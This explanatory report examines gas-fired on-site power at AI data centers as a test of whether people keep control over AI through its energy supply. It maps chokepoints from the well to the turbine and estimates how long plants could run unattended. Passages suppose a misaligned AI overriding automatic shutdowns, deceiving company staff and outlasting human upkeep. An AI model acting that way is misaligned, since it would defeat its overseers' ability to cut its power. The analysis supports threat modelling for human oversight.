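# Natural gas supply and human control over AI data centers that generate their own power

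## On-site gas power and the claim that AI depends on human-run electricity

An AI data center is a campus of buildings full of the chips that train and run AI models. It uses electricity day and night. The Irish Times' *AI data centre growth means more coal and gas plants, IEA says* (2025) reports that some of the largest planned sites would use as much electricity as five million homes. Most data centers buy their power from the public grid, but since 2024 developers have begun to build private power plants beside them, most of which burn natural gas. The industry calls this behind-the-meter generation, or on-site generation, because the power never passes through a utility's meter. A site that generates its own power may or may not also have a grid connection.

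These plants bear on an argument in AI safety that AI depends on people because they supply its electricity. People approve, build and operate the power stations, and repair the lines after storms. If a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, began to act against the people around it, they could cut its power. If it somehow got rid of them, the power would fail because nobody would be left to do this work. On this view, people keep some control over AI until machines can maintain and expand themselves without human labor, a condition that the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls "self-sufficient AI".

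A data center with its own gas turbines may depend on the gas supply instead of the grid. No utility can disconnect it, and a nearby blackout does not cut its power. If people's control over AI depends on the grid, each private power plant weakens that control a little. But the turbines run only while gas arrives, and the gas comes from wells that may be hundreds of miles away, through pipelines that other people own and run. This dependence could be weaker or stronger than dependence on the grid. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, because most of the projects are there.

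### Why developers build their own plants

Developers generate their own power mainly because connecting to the grid takes so long. A developer who requests a large connection must wait for a study of what the grid would need to serve the site, such as a new transmission line or larger transformers, and then for the upgrades to be built. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a June 2026 survey by the research firm Cleanview, puts the wait at up to seven years in the Virginia district with the country's best-known cluster of data centers. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) gives an upper limit of a decade. In Ohio, the utility AEP refused all new data center agreements from March 2023 to July 2025. ERCOT, the main grid operator in Texas, reported that about 226 gigawatts of large customers were waiting for a connection in late 2025, nearly four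 times the figure of a year earlier. (A gigawatt, or GW, is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) estimates that the whole US grid has never connected more than about 10 GW of new data center demand in a single year.

Waiting is also expensive. Thomas estimates that an AI data center brings in $10–12 million a year per megawatt, and at least one contract fits that estimate. In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW, or $11.6 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, opening a 1 GW site two years early brings in more than $20 billion in additional revenue. Developers will therefore accept generators that burn more fuel and cost more than a grid connection. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI showed how much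 time this can save when it trucked gas generators to its Colossus site in Memphis and had the first chips running after about four months.

Some of these sites are islanded, meaning they have no connection to the public grid. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes one in Sterling, Virginia, which Vantage Data Centers has run entirely on its own gas turbines since September 2025. Many islanded sites will later connect to the grid, as Vantage plans to do eventually. Meta's plant in El Paso, which has 813 small generators, will run off-grid for five years, after which Thomas expects the local utility to seek approval to connect it. At Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's campus in Texas, the turbines can become emergency backup once the grid connection is large enough and has proved reliable. Only a few developers, such as those behind the Joule campus in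 Utah and the Monarch campus in West Virginia, describe a site that makes all its own power with no utility connection.

Latitude Media reported in July 2026 that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects most data centers to have grid connections, and that only one fully off-grid facility existed at the time, xAI's Colossus 2. Vantage's Virginia site seems to be a second, but it may not have been counted because Vantage plans to connect it to the grid. In September, SemiAnalysis described OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of computing load, as about to start operating.

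A data center with a grid connection and enough turbines to carry its full load has two power supplies, and anyone who wanted to stop it would have to cut both. An islanded site does not need the utility, but apart from what its batteries and tanks hold, it depends entirely on its gas supply. The hardest sites to switch off from outside are therefore probably those that begin as islands and later join the grid while keeping their turbines in working order. Such sites may become common. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that many on-site plants that developers intend as a stopgap could keep running long after the grid connection arrives, because the owner will already have paid for them.

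### How much exists and how much is only planned

In March 2026, BloombergNEF counted about 2 GW of on-site gas generation operating at data centers worldwide and about 114 GW planned across 115 projects, almost 90% of them in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

Cleanview has followed the American projects more closely, using permits, company filings and satellite images. Its first survey, *Bypassing the Grid* (February 2026), found 46 US data centers with a combined 56 GW that planned to make their own power. By June the list had grown to 59 sites and about 90 GW. Thomas sorted that capacity by status and found that 60% had only been announced, 36% had permits, a little over 1% was under construction and 2.2% was running. xAI owned three quarters of the running capacity.

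By October developers had announced more than 100 plants with over 115 GW of capacity. Newsroom America gives Cleanview's count as 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction. Thomas had expected only about 3 GW to be operating by the end of the year. The new figures seem inconsistent with a Cleanview notice of 21 October. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* says that operating capacity had "nearly doubled" since June and that construction had roughly quadrupled, but compared with the June report, the rises would be about two and a half times and fourteen times. Cleanview may have revised its June baseline when it moved to a daily tracker.

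Other counts are higher still, but they are easy to misread side by side because they measure different things. S&P Global's energy analysts tracked 130 North American projects totaling 186 GW (DiChristopher and Staines, 2026), but that figure is the capacity of the data centers, some of which may draw only part of their power from on-site plants. In *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, Martos (2026) counted 189 GW of American gas plants for the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor. She included any plant whose main customer is a data center, whether or not it is behind the meter. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) reports BloombergNEF's newest total, 181 GW worldwide, of which 165 GW is American. The date of each count also matters, because new announcements can double a list within half a year.

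| Date (2026) | Source | What the count covers | Planned, GW | Under construction, GW | Operating, GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Cleanview | US data centers planning their own power | 56 | not given | not given |
| March | Bloomberg Law | On-site gas plants, worldwide | 114 | 7.5 | 2 |
| First quarter | DiChristopher and Staines | North American data centers planning on-site power (size of the data centers) | 186 | not given | not given |
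| June | Thomas | US data centers planning their own power | 90 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| August | Martos | US gas plants mainly serving data centers | 189 | 16.9 | not given |
| October | Newsroom America | US on-site gas plants | over 115 | 15.8 | 4.9 |
| November | EconoTimes | Gas plants alongside data centers, worldwide | 181 | not given | not given |

Forecasts of what developers will actually build are far lower than any of the planning totals. The energy data company Enverus forecasts that on-site plants will serve 22.5 GW of new US data center demand between 2026 and 2030, about 36% of the industry's new demand (Haubert 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*). S&P's analysts expect 22–32 GW in North America by the end of the decade. These figures are for demand, and the plants need somewhat more capacity than that because each site needs spare generators in case one breaks. Enverus expects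 31.6 GW of generators to serve 25.5 GW of demand from all new industrial sites, including data centers.

A cruder method gives a similar result. Thomas estimated in an Axios story, reprinted by Human Progress, that about 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically reached operation, and 30% of 115 GW is about 35 GW. The rate may be lower for current proposals, because developers often announce several sites while meaning to build only one, and BloombergNEF found that companies that had never built a data center were behind 52 of the 100 largest US projects. Still, these estimates all suggest tens of gigawatts by around 2030, which is far less than developers have announced but much more than the 4.9 GW running now.

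### The grid runs on gas too

Data centers that run on US grid power also depend on gas, which fuels about 40% of the grid's electricity, more than any other source. Nuclear and renewables together provide roughly another 40%, and coal most of the rest. In April 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) put gas at 40% of US data centers' electricity demand. The agency now expects about 60%, according to Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers*.

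In some regions, the grid is not moving away from gas. In August 2026, PJM, which runs the grid in parts of 13 states from Illinois to Washington, D.C., accepted proposals for more than 200 GW of new power plants, and nearly half of that capacity would burn gas. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) cites an estimate by Kevin Kircher of Purdue University that building all of it would raise the fossil share on PJM's grid from 61% to 67%.

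The same pipeline often supplies both on-site plants and power stations on the grid. National Fuel Gas, a company in the Marcellus gas region, is enlarging its Line N pipeline in western Pennsylvania, and its chief executive told investors that he expected further expansions to supply both on-site plants at data centers and power stations that feed PJM. A data center that leaves the grid to burn this gas in its own turbines loses access to the grid's other sources of power. When a pipeline fails, the grid operator can turn to nuclear, coal, hydroelectric, wind and solar plants, as far as they have output to spare.

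Pipeline companies measure gas flow in millions or billions of cubic feet per day (MMcf/d and Bcf/d). Contracts often use the dekatherm, which is a million British thermal units (Btu) of heat, or the energy in a little under 1,000 cubic feet of gas. A generator's heat rate is the fuel energy, in Btu, that it uses to produce each kilowatt-hour of electricity, so a lower heat rate means a more efficient generator.

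A 1 GW gas plant at full output generates 24 million kilowatt-hours a day. At an illustrative heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, it burns 216 billion Btu of gas a day, or roughly 210 MMcf/d. Prime Data Centers expects a planned site in northern Pennsylvania to need more than 100,000 dekatherms a day within a few years, enough to run about 460 MW at the same heat rate. All the on-site plants that Cleanview counts as operating would use about 1 Bcf/d at full output.

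### Permission, interruption and upkeep

There are many human chokepoints between the well and the turbine, places where continued power depends on the decisions or work of a limited number of people. People can matter in quite different ways at these places, which tend to be conflated in arguments about AI and electricity.

Permission is approval that has to come before a supply exists. Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centers for two months in the autumn of 2026, then resumed, and by November data centers there held permits for about 26 GW, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Officials lose most of this control once they grant a permit. Gina Hinojosa, the state's governor-elect, had campaigned on a pause in data center permits but conceded that she could not stop sites that already had them. Permission also depends on enforcement.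 xAI ran some of its Memphis turbines without permits and has been in legal battles over them since.

Interruption means stopping a supply that is already flowing. For example, a gas company worker who finds a leak closes the valve at the meter, and the stove goes out. Similarly, a 2025 Texas law, SB6, lets ERCOT disconnect electricity customers larger than 75 MW when the grid is under strain. Thomas suspects that the law pushed some developers in the state toward generating their own power. Interruption requires a person who can reach the valve or switch, knows there is a reason to use it, and acts before the other side finds a way around it.

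On-site power plants need a good deal of upkeep, and much of it takes rare skills. Tim Hade of the energy company Voltus, talking about the electrical specialists needed for a data center's private grid, said that "there just aren’t enough of those people". If every technician stayed at home, the plant would eventually stop running whatever anyone intended, though that might take days or years.

Evidence that people could switch off a dangerous AI does not show that an AI would need people to survive, or vice versa, because the first claim is about interrupting the power supply and the second is about maintaining it. A pipeline valve that a single operator can close from a desk gives people a strong means of interruption, but it may also stay open for years with hardly anyone touching it.

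## What the generators on the site burn and who keeps them running

The gas supply ends at the generators on the site, where people can stop the power most directly. Developers use four kinds: large turbines, small turbines, piston engines and fuel cells. The choice affects how much gas a site has to buy and how much regular work the generators need to keep running.

### The four kinds of generator

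A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through blades that spin a generator. The large models that utilities use typically produce 100–300 MW each, and the biggest produce more. The developers of Project Jupiter, a campus in southern New Mexico that OpenAI will use, first planned two plants with turbines of this size, totaling 2,210 MW, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Project Jupiter*. Some plants, called combined-cycle plants, also use the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. This saves a lot of fuel, but the plants take longer to build.

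Most of the turbines now running at data centers are much smaller. Many are aeroderivative, or adapted from jet engines. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) gives a size of about 30–60 MW each for turbines used at data centers. One Mitsubishi model of about 30 MW can be ready a day after it reaches the site, although buyers wait 18–24 months for delivery. Cleanview counts nearly 60 turbines at xAI's two sites near Memphis, with a combined capacity of 1.5 GW, or about 25 MW each. Vantage's islanded site in Virginia has eight turbines.

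Piston engines work like a truck engine that runs on natural gas. The models that Ghosh and colleagues describe produce 5–18 MW each, but some sites use far smaller ones. Because turbines take so long to arrive, Ghosh and colleagues suggest combining them with engines, for example six 38 MW turbines and 20 engines for a total of 340 MW.

Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Statement of Basis* (2026), which accompanies a draft air permit for Project Jupiter, describes the model made by Bloom Energy. Each cell is a ceramic sheet coated on both sides. On one side, gas mixes with steam and forms a hydrogen-rich fuel. Oxygen ions from the air on the other side cross the ceramic and combine with this fuel, which produces electricity, water, heat and carbon dioxide. The reaction runs at 700–900 degrees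 Celsius. Bloom packs hundreds of cells into a power module, and several modules into a cabinet that produces 325 kW, or 260 kW in a smaller version.

| Generator | Size of one unit | Heat rate, Btu per kWh | Start from cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large turbine | 100–300 MW or more | 8,000–9,000 alone, 5,500–6,500 in a combined cycle | tens of minutes alone, hours in a combined cycle |
| Small turbine | 30–60 MW | 8,500–9,700 | about 10 minutes |
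| Piston engine | 5–18 MW | 6,800–7,600 | up to 5 minutes |
| Fuel cell | 0.26–0.325 MW | about 6,500 | many hours |

The sizes come from Ghosh and colleagues and from the New Mexico papers, as do the start times for small turbines and engines. The heat rates for large turbines and the remaining start times are typical engineering values, not measurements from these sites.

The heat rates for small turbines and engines are less certain. A kilowatt-hour contains 3,412 Btu, so a generator's heat rate is 3,412 divided by its efficiency. Ghosh and colleagues list an efficiency of 45–50% for turbines and 35–40% for engines, but they seem to have swapped the two. A small turbine without a steam cycle loses much of its heat through the exhaust and rarely gets far above 40%, whereas the best large engines approach 50%. The table therefore uses 35–40% for turbines and 45–50% for engines. Manufacturers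 also usually quote efficiency without counting the heat lost in exhaust steam, so turbines and engines probably use about a tenth more gas than the table shows. The fuel cell figure already includes this heat because it is based on the volume of gas in the draft permit.

### How much gas a site needs

A site's daily use of gas follows from a short formula:

fuel per day = power × 24 hours × heat rate

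A 1 GW site that uses 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour burns the 210 MMcf/d mentioned earlier, and its gas use rises by about 23 MMcf/d for each additional 1,000 Btu in the heat rate. A 1 GW site with inefficient turbines might need 240 MMcf/d, while one with fuel cells might need about 150.

Project Jupiter shows how easily a pipeline's size can mislead. A Federal Register notice (2026) describes a planned lateral to the site, nearly 18 miles long and 24 inches in diameter, that could deliver 400,000 dekatherms a day. Source New Mexico's *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for New Mexico data center* reports this capacity as 400 MMcf/d. The site is now due to have up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, so the lateral would supply about 163 MMcf/d per gigawatt, well below 210 MMcf/d.

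The pipeline company applied in January 2026, when the plan was still for turbines. Oracle (2026), which will lease the campus, didn't announce until April that fuel cells would replace both the turbines and the diesel generators. So although fuel cells are more efficient than most turbines, that can't be why the developers chose this pipeline size. To run at full output on 400,000 dekatherms a day, the original 2,210 MW would have needed a heat rate of about 7,500 Btu per kWh. Large turbines can do that only in a combined cycle, so the developers probably meant either to add steam turbines or to keep some of the machines in reserve.

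The New Mexico Environment Department's *New Source Review Permit* (2026), a July draft that the state had not issued, would limit the plant's fuel cells to 136,782 million cubic feet of gas a year, or about 375 MMcf/d. It would also limit their annual generation to what 2,462 MW of fuel cells would produce at full output all year. Dividing the gas limit by the electricity limit gives a heat rate of about 6,500 Btu/kWh, or roughly 152 MMcf/d per gigawatt.

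Actual gas use may be much lower. In October, Oracle and the plant's owner proposed a cap on the fuel cells' output, which would cut projected greenhouse gas emissions from about 8.8 million to 5.7 million tons a year, according to WebWire's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%, Including Greenhouse Gases*. Nearly all of these emissions come from the gas itself, so if the efficiency stays the same, the site would use about 240 MMcf/d and generate about 1.6 GW on average under the cap. Oracle says the computing capacity remains unchanged, so much of the 2.45 GW seems to be spare equipment.

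### Why islanded sites need spare units and batteries

When a turbine breaks down or needs planned service, a site on the public grid can draw more power from outside, but an islanded site has to make up the loss with its other machines. Willis, in *Williams, the Pipeline Company, Is Speedily Providing Power to Data Centers*, relays an interview in which Jaclyn Presnal, who runs the power business at Williams, said that data center customers want power between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. At 99.9%, a site can be without full power for almost nine hours a year, and at 99.999%, for about five minutes.

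No single generator is that reliable, but a group with spares can be. Suppose a site needs ten turbines to carry its load, each is available 95% of the time, and they break down independently. With exactly ten turbines, the site can carry its full load only 60% of the time. With twelve it can do so 98% of the time, and with fourteen, 99.96%. To pass 99.9%, the site must therefore buy 40% more turbines than its load requires. This is why Presnal prefers many small turbines to one large combined-cycle plant, where a single incident could cut off the whole supply.

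Some AI companies may accept lower availability. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of an interruption from the price at which a company could rent out its idle chips. By that measure, raising availability from 90% to 99% is worth about $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, and each further step, to 99.9% and then 99.99%, is worth about a tenth as much as the one before. A company that only trains models, and can resume a run after a blackout, might save money by installing fewer spare generators.

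The calculation also assumes that breakdowns are independent, but fourteen turbines on one pipeline all lose their fuel if the gas stops. Spare turbines help when a site's own machines fail, but they don't make it less dependent on the gas supply.

Batteries handle sudden changes in demand. An islanded site has to match generation to demand at every moment. Its generators speed up if the chips suddenly draw less power and slow down if the chips draw more. When the speed drifts too far, protective equipment disconnects the generators, and the site can lose power. The public grid spreads a sudden change in one customer's demand over thousands of generators, but an islanded site has only its own generators to absorb it.

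AI training causes unusually large and quick changes in power demand because thousands of chips work through the same calculation at once, then pause together to exchange results or save their progress. Newkirk and colleagues note that a single server's power use can change by thousands of watts within milliseconds, and that all the servers working on the same training run change together. In *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyzed recordings of the power that AI chips drew. They found that power use rose and fell regularly in time with the training steps, and that most of the variation during training occurred over a timescale of seconds. A network fault can also leave the chips idle for up to several seconds, according to Ghosh and colleagues.

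Turbines can't follow such changes. Ghosh and colleagues say that turbines adjust by about 10–15% of their load per minute, while piston engines manage more than 100% and lithium-ion batteries respond in about a tenth of a second. If a 1 GW site suddenly needed 300 MW less, its turbines would take two to three minutes to adjust, and batteries would have to absorb the excess in the meantime. That is only about 5–8 megawatt-hours, roughly what one modern battery container holds. But if each container takes an hour to charge fully, the site would need about 50 of them to absorb 300 MW at once.

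When full, those 50 containers could run the whole site for about 18 minutes. Presnal said that Williams also uses batteries to carry the load when a generator fails. A few minutes is enough time to start a spare, but not to wait out a gas stoppage. Operators can use fewer batteries by setting the chips to change their power use more gradually or to waste some power during a pause. The stability of an islanded site therefore depends partly on the software that runs its chips.

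### The work of keeping a plant running

A gas plant needs fairly little labor from day to day. Operators watch temperatures, pressures and vibration from a control room, start and stop units as demand changes, and walk around the site to look for leaks. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five employees, because a week has 168 hours and people need time off. A large gas plant on the grid typically employs a few dozen people.

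The heavier work follows the number of hours that a machine has run. A generator that never stops runs 8,760 hours a year. Schedules differ by model, but these intervals are typical:

- On a piston engine, technicians change the oil and spark plugs every one to four thousand hours, or several times a year. A full overhaul comes after about 60,000 hours.
- On an aeroderivative turbine, they replace air filters and wash the compressor during the year. The parts exposed to the hottest gas need repair after about 25,000 hours, just under three years, and the whole engine needs an overhaul after about 50,000.
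- A large turbine has a similar rhythm, with a major inspection after roughly 48,000 hours.

Small generators are easier to replace but need more maintenance in total. If each of the 813 generators at Meta's plant in El Paso ran continuously and needed a service every 2,000 hours, technicians would have to complete about ten services a day. With an aeroderivative turbine, a crew can swap the worn engine for another and send the old one to a workshop. The site is running again within days, but this depends on a workshop elsewhere having a spare engine and people who can rebuild the old one.

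The papers for Project Jupiter describe upkeep in more detail than most. Bloom's crews would replace the power modules about every five years while the rest of the plant keeps running. They would also replace the material that removes sulfur from the gas every two years, and blowers and other small parts as they fail. A plant of 2,462 MW needs more than 7,500 cabinets, so once the modules begin to age, crews would have to replace those in about four cabinets every day. The sulfur removal equipment has about 95 units with two tanks each, so crews would refill nearly two tanks a week.

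These figures come from the applicant, and the New Mexico Environment Department said it could not verify how much maintenance the units would need. The largest operating Bloom plant in its comparison has a capacity of about 25 MW, a hundredth of the capacity planned for Project Jupiter.

Crews also need parts, and few companies make them. Replacing the modules of a 2.45 GW plant every five years takes about 490 MW of new modules a year. That is about half of what Bloom could manufacture annually in early 2026, and a quarter of the 2 GW it hoped to reach by year's end. If the factory stopped production, the site could gradually lose power as its modules wore out, even if it kept all its technicians.

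Turbine owners depend on a similarly small group of manufacturers. The National Law Review reports that global orders for gas turbines have reached 110 GW, while factories can make only 60–70 GW. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, attributes the bottleneck partly to a shortage of specialized workers and delays in hot-section components, the parts exposed to the hottest gas. These parts also wear out in existing turbines, so owners who need replacements may have to compete with buyers of new turbines.

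### How long a plant could run with nobody there

The upkeep argument depends on what would happen if gas kept arriving but nobody came to work. Sensors and software already do much of the monitoring. The New Mexico Environment Department would require Project Jupiter to monitor gas pressure and temperature continuously in every fuel cell unit, with automatic controls that shut down and isolate a unit when a reading leaves the safe range. Without a technician to repair it, that unit would stay off. The plant would lose units one at a time, unless a fault in shared equipment stopped them all at once.

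A rough estimate is possible for turbines. Take the site with fourteen turbines that needs ten, and assume that all fourteen share the load. Suppose that each runs for an average of 1,000 hours before it stops with a fault that software can't clear. The site falls below full power at the fifth such fault, which on average comes after:

1,000 × (1/14 + 1/13 + 1/12 + 1/11 + 1/10) ≈ 420 hours

That is about two and a half weeks. If each turbine lasts 3,000 hours on average, full power lasts about seven and a half weeks. If the site switched off enough chips to need only five turbines, it could run for about seven weeks in the first case and almost five months in the second.

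The figures of 1,000 and 3,000 hours are assumptions, not test results. The formula also treats faults as independent, but a clogged gas filter, a failed control system or a battery fault could stop everything on the first day. An AI that controlled the plant's software might delay some stops by overriding the automatic shutdowns, but that could wreck the machines, and the AI couldn't replace a broken part without suitable robots.

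Piston engines would probably last for a shorter time, perhaps a few weeks, because they consume oil and need frequent service. Fuel cells might last longest, because they have few moving parts, the plant would have thousands of units, and the sulfur removal material lasts about two years. If the shared equipment held up, a fuel cell plant might run for many months at gradually falling output, though no plant of that size has operated yet.

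An AI that lost all human help would therefore probably have weeks or months before its generators failed, and could extend that time by using less power. The data center itself might fail sooner, because its cooling pumps and chips also break. The plant needs people for upkeep, but withholding that upkeep would stop the power slowly. Operators on the site could stop it in minutes by shutting down the generators or closing the valve where gas enters. Even the thousands of fuel cells at Project Jupiter would get their gas through the plant's inlet.

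### Who runs the plants

The company that uses the chips often doesn't run the generators. xAI has bought some of its turbines and leased others, and Vantage operates its own plant in Virginia. At Project Jupiter, the draft permit names Yucca Growth Infrastructure as the owner of the power plant and Bloom as its operator. Other companies are developing the data center, Oracle will lease it for 18 years, and OpenAI will use it. Staff from Bloom, which also makes the generators, would therefore run the plant and replace the modules. If Bloom withdrew its staff, the owner would probably struggle to find anyone else with the parts and knowledge.

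Under this arrangement, people outside the AI company help maintain the power supply and can play a part in interrupting it. An AI that had deceived or persuaded everyone at OpenAI would still depend on Bloom's technicians. But the technicians are a safeguard only if they have some reason to suspect a problem. A technician who replaces a module on schedule has no special insight into what the chips are doing, and Bloom's contract presumably obliges it to keep the power on.

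VoltaGrid, a Houston company, owns and runs gas engines at customers' sites and sells the customers the electricity, so they also rely on an outside crew. Williams, one of the largest pipeline companies in the United States, announced plans in February 2026 for 6 GW of power projects for data centers by the early 2030s, in addition to about 1.4 GW already under development. The first projects use small turbines. At its Socrates project in Ohio, Williams would both supply the gas and generate and deliver the electricity. It is to build a lateral of about 20 miles to two interstate pipelines that other companies own, and its marketing business, Sequent, will buy the gas.

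If separate companies sold the gas, owned the lateral and operated the plant, each could independently stop the power. When Williams does all three, the supply can still be stopped at the same physical places, but a single management controls them. This could make an emergency shutdown quicker, because one call could reach the people who run both the turbines and the lateral, with no dispute between companies over who bears the cost. But it also removes independent decision-makers. If Williams's managers were mistaken, deceived or unwilling to lose the revenue, no separate gas seller or plant operator could overrule them by refusing to continue. The nearest outside companies able to cut off the gas would be the owners of the two interstate pipelines, and either pipeline might be able to keep the turbines running if the other stopped.

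## How gas reaches the site, and how long the pipe lasts if the flow stops

The gas that a data center burns may travel hundreds of miles through pipes owned by several companies. A failure along the way rarely stops the generators immediately, because the pipe between the failure and the site still holds pressurized gas. How long that gas lasts depends mostly on where the failure happens. If the failure is near the site's fence, the gas may last for seconds, whereas a halt in drilling might not affect the site for months.

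### From the well to the main pipeline

Most American gas comes from shale, a rock so dense that companies have to crack it with high-pressure water before the gas will flow out. A good new shale well might start at 10–20 MMcf/d, so a 1 GW site that burns 210 MMcf/d needs the output of roughly 10–20 new wells. The country has hundreds of thousands of gas wells, so the site's turbines are unaffected when one stops. But a shale well's output commonly falls by more than half in its first year, and companies have to keep drilling to replace the lost gas. If all drilling stopped, the existing wells would keep producing, but a little less each month, and buyers would compete for what was left.

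Gathering lines, which are small pipes at fairly low pressure, carry gas from a group of wells to a processing plant. Where the well pressure is too low to push the gas that far, compressors in the field raise the pressure. If a gathering line fails, the wells that feed it have no outlet until someone repairs it, but the rest of the field keeps producing.

Raw gas contains water, heavier hydrocarbons that can condense into liquid, and sometimes carbon dioxide or hydrogen sulfide. The processing plant removes these. The limit on water is strict, typically seven pounds per million cubic feet of gas, according to INGAA's *The Interstate Natural Gas Transmission System*, a white paper from about 2010 by the trade association of the interstate pipeline companies. When a plant stops, the producers that rely on it usually have to close their wells or burn off the gas, but the turbines hundreds of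 miles away keep running as long as other plants feed the same pipeline. If gas is badly treated, liquid droplets can damage a turbine, and extra sulfur would use up a fuel cell plant's sulfur-removal material sooner.

The gas goes from the plant into a main pipeline, a buried steel tube often two to four feet wide. INGAA gives typical pressures of 500–1,800 pounds per square inch (psi), compared with 14.7 psi for the atmosphere at sea level. With proper maintenance, it is not unusual for a pipe to still be in use after 50 years. The gas typically moves at 10–20 miles per hour, so a journey of 500 miles takes more than a day.

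Every major interstate pipeline in the United States connects to others. INGAA counts about 1,400 points where gas can pass from one pipeline to another, 5,000 where it enters the network and 11,000 where it leaves. The gas that reaches any one turbine is therefore a mixture from many wells, regardless of who sold it. If one source fails, a pipeline can often take more from another, as long as that source has gas to spare and the pipes in between have room for it.

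### Why the gas needs compressors

Gas flows from higher pressure to lower pressure and loses pressure to friction against the pipe wall as it goes. Engineers estimate the loss with a formula that, in simplified form, is:

(pressure at the start)² − (pressure at the end)² = k × length × (flow)²

The factor k depends mainly on the width of the pipe and is far smaller for a wide one. Because the formula uses the squares of the pressures, pressure falls more steeply with distance. Suppose gas leaves a station at 1,000 psi and arrives 70 miles later at 750 psi. After another 70 miles without recompression, it would be at about 350 psi, having lost 400 psi instead of 250. The same flow couldn't get through a third 70-mile stretch. The loss steepens because gas expands as its pressure falls, so it has to move faster to deliver the same amount, and faster gas loses more pressure to friction.

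Compressor stations restore the pressure before this happens. *Natural Gas Compressor Stations on the Interstate Pipeline Network* (2007), a survey by EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, counted 1,201 of them on the interstate main lines in 2006, usually 50–100 miles apart. The average station raised the pressure by 250 psi, based on data for about a thousand of them. New pipelines have similar spacing. *Desert Southwest Expansion Project*, a web page by FERC, the federal regulator of interstate pipelines, describes a planned 520-mile line across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona with nine compressor stations, or roughly one every 58 miles. The stations would average more than 44,000 horsepower each, about three times the 2006 average, because the four-foot-wide pipe has to carry so much gas.

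Inside a station, filters first remove any liquid and dirt. The gas then passes through several compressors, usually side by side, and through coolers, because compression heats the gas and hot gas can damage the pipe's coating. Most stations power their compressors by burning a little of the gas that flows through them, although some use electric motors and so depend on the grid. The average station in 2006 had about 14,000 horsepower, or 10.5 MW. At a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, it would burn about 2.4 MMcf/d at full power, a third of 1% of the gas it could move. A pipeline with gas-fired stations can therefore keep running through a blackout for as long as gas keeps entering it.

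If a compressor station stops, gas can usually bypass it, but less gets through. In the example above, the gas would have to travel 140 miles without being recompressed. If it still had to reach the next station at 750 psi, the formula gives a flow of about 71% of normal. The pressure at the turbine would fall over some hours, and the pipeline company might have to reduce deliveries to some customers. A complete stop is less common than a partial one, since EIA found that the average station had about four compressors and not all of them ran at once. Even in 2006, most stations had no staff on site, and the company monitored them from a distant control room.

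Compressors also determine how quickly the gas network can grow to serve new plants. A company can push more gas through an existing pipe by adding compressor horsepower. Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC advances three gas pipeline projects* reports that one pipeline in Texas and Louisiana is gaining 300,000 dekatherms a day of capacity this way, without new main pipe. The gas is for export terminals, but the same amount would run about 1.4 GW of turbines at 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour. If the added compressors stopped, the pipe would carry only about as much as it did before.

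### Storage, the lateral and the gate

Companies also store gas underground, in old gas fields, water-bearing rock and caverns dissolved out of salt. They inject it when demand is low, mostly in summer, and withdraw it in winter. INGAA counts 400 such sites, which together typically hold nearly four trillion cubic feet of usable gas at the start of winter, or roughly six weeks of average national consumption. Storage can therefore make up for a large loss of production for much longer than the gas in the pipes can. But a storage field can release only a limited amount each day, and some regions lack the right geology. Losing a storage field on a mild day would make no difference to a turbine, but it could lower the pressure in the region on a very cold day, when homes and power stations are already taking all that the wells and pipelines can deliver.

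Gas reaches the site from the pipeline network through a single branch pipe, called the lateral. FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) describes a metering and regulation station at each end of the 18-mile lateral planned for Project Jupiter. It mentions no compressor, so the gas would apparently travel on the pressure of the existing pipeline that supplies it. The friction formula suggests that this pressure would be enough. If the gas started at 800–900 psi, a full flow of 400 MMcf/d would lose about 80–90 psi on the way. If the lateral closed, no other pipe in the plan could replace it, however much gas was available in the main line.

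At the fence, the metering and regulation station measures the gas, so that the owner can be billed for it, and lowers the pressure to a level that suits the generators. Gas cools when its pressure drops, so these stations often heat it first to keep ice and liquids from forming. Beyond this point there is almost no reserve. If 1,000 feet of 24-inch pipe lay between the station and the turbines, and its pressure could fall by 5 bar before they stopped, it would supply a full flow of 400 MMcf/d for less than four seconds. (A bar is 14.5 psi, or about the pressure of the atmosphere.)

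A turbine keeps running for a time after its gas supply begins to fail. As the pressure falls, the turbine's control system opens the fuel valve wider to keep the same amount of gas flowing. When the valve can open no further, output drops, and below a set pressure the controls shut the turbine down to protect it. Until then, the people and software that run the data center have time to switch off chips to make the remaining gas last longer.

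### How much usable gas a pipe holds

Engineers call the gas inside a pipeline its line pack. Only part of it is any use to the customer, because the generators stop well before the pipe is empty. The usable part is:

usable line pack = pipe volume × (usable pressure drop ÷ standard pressure) × (standard temperature ÷ gas temperature) ÷ Z

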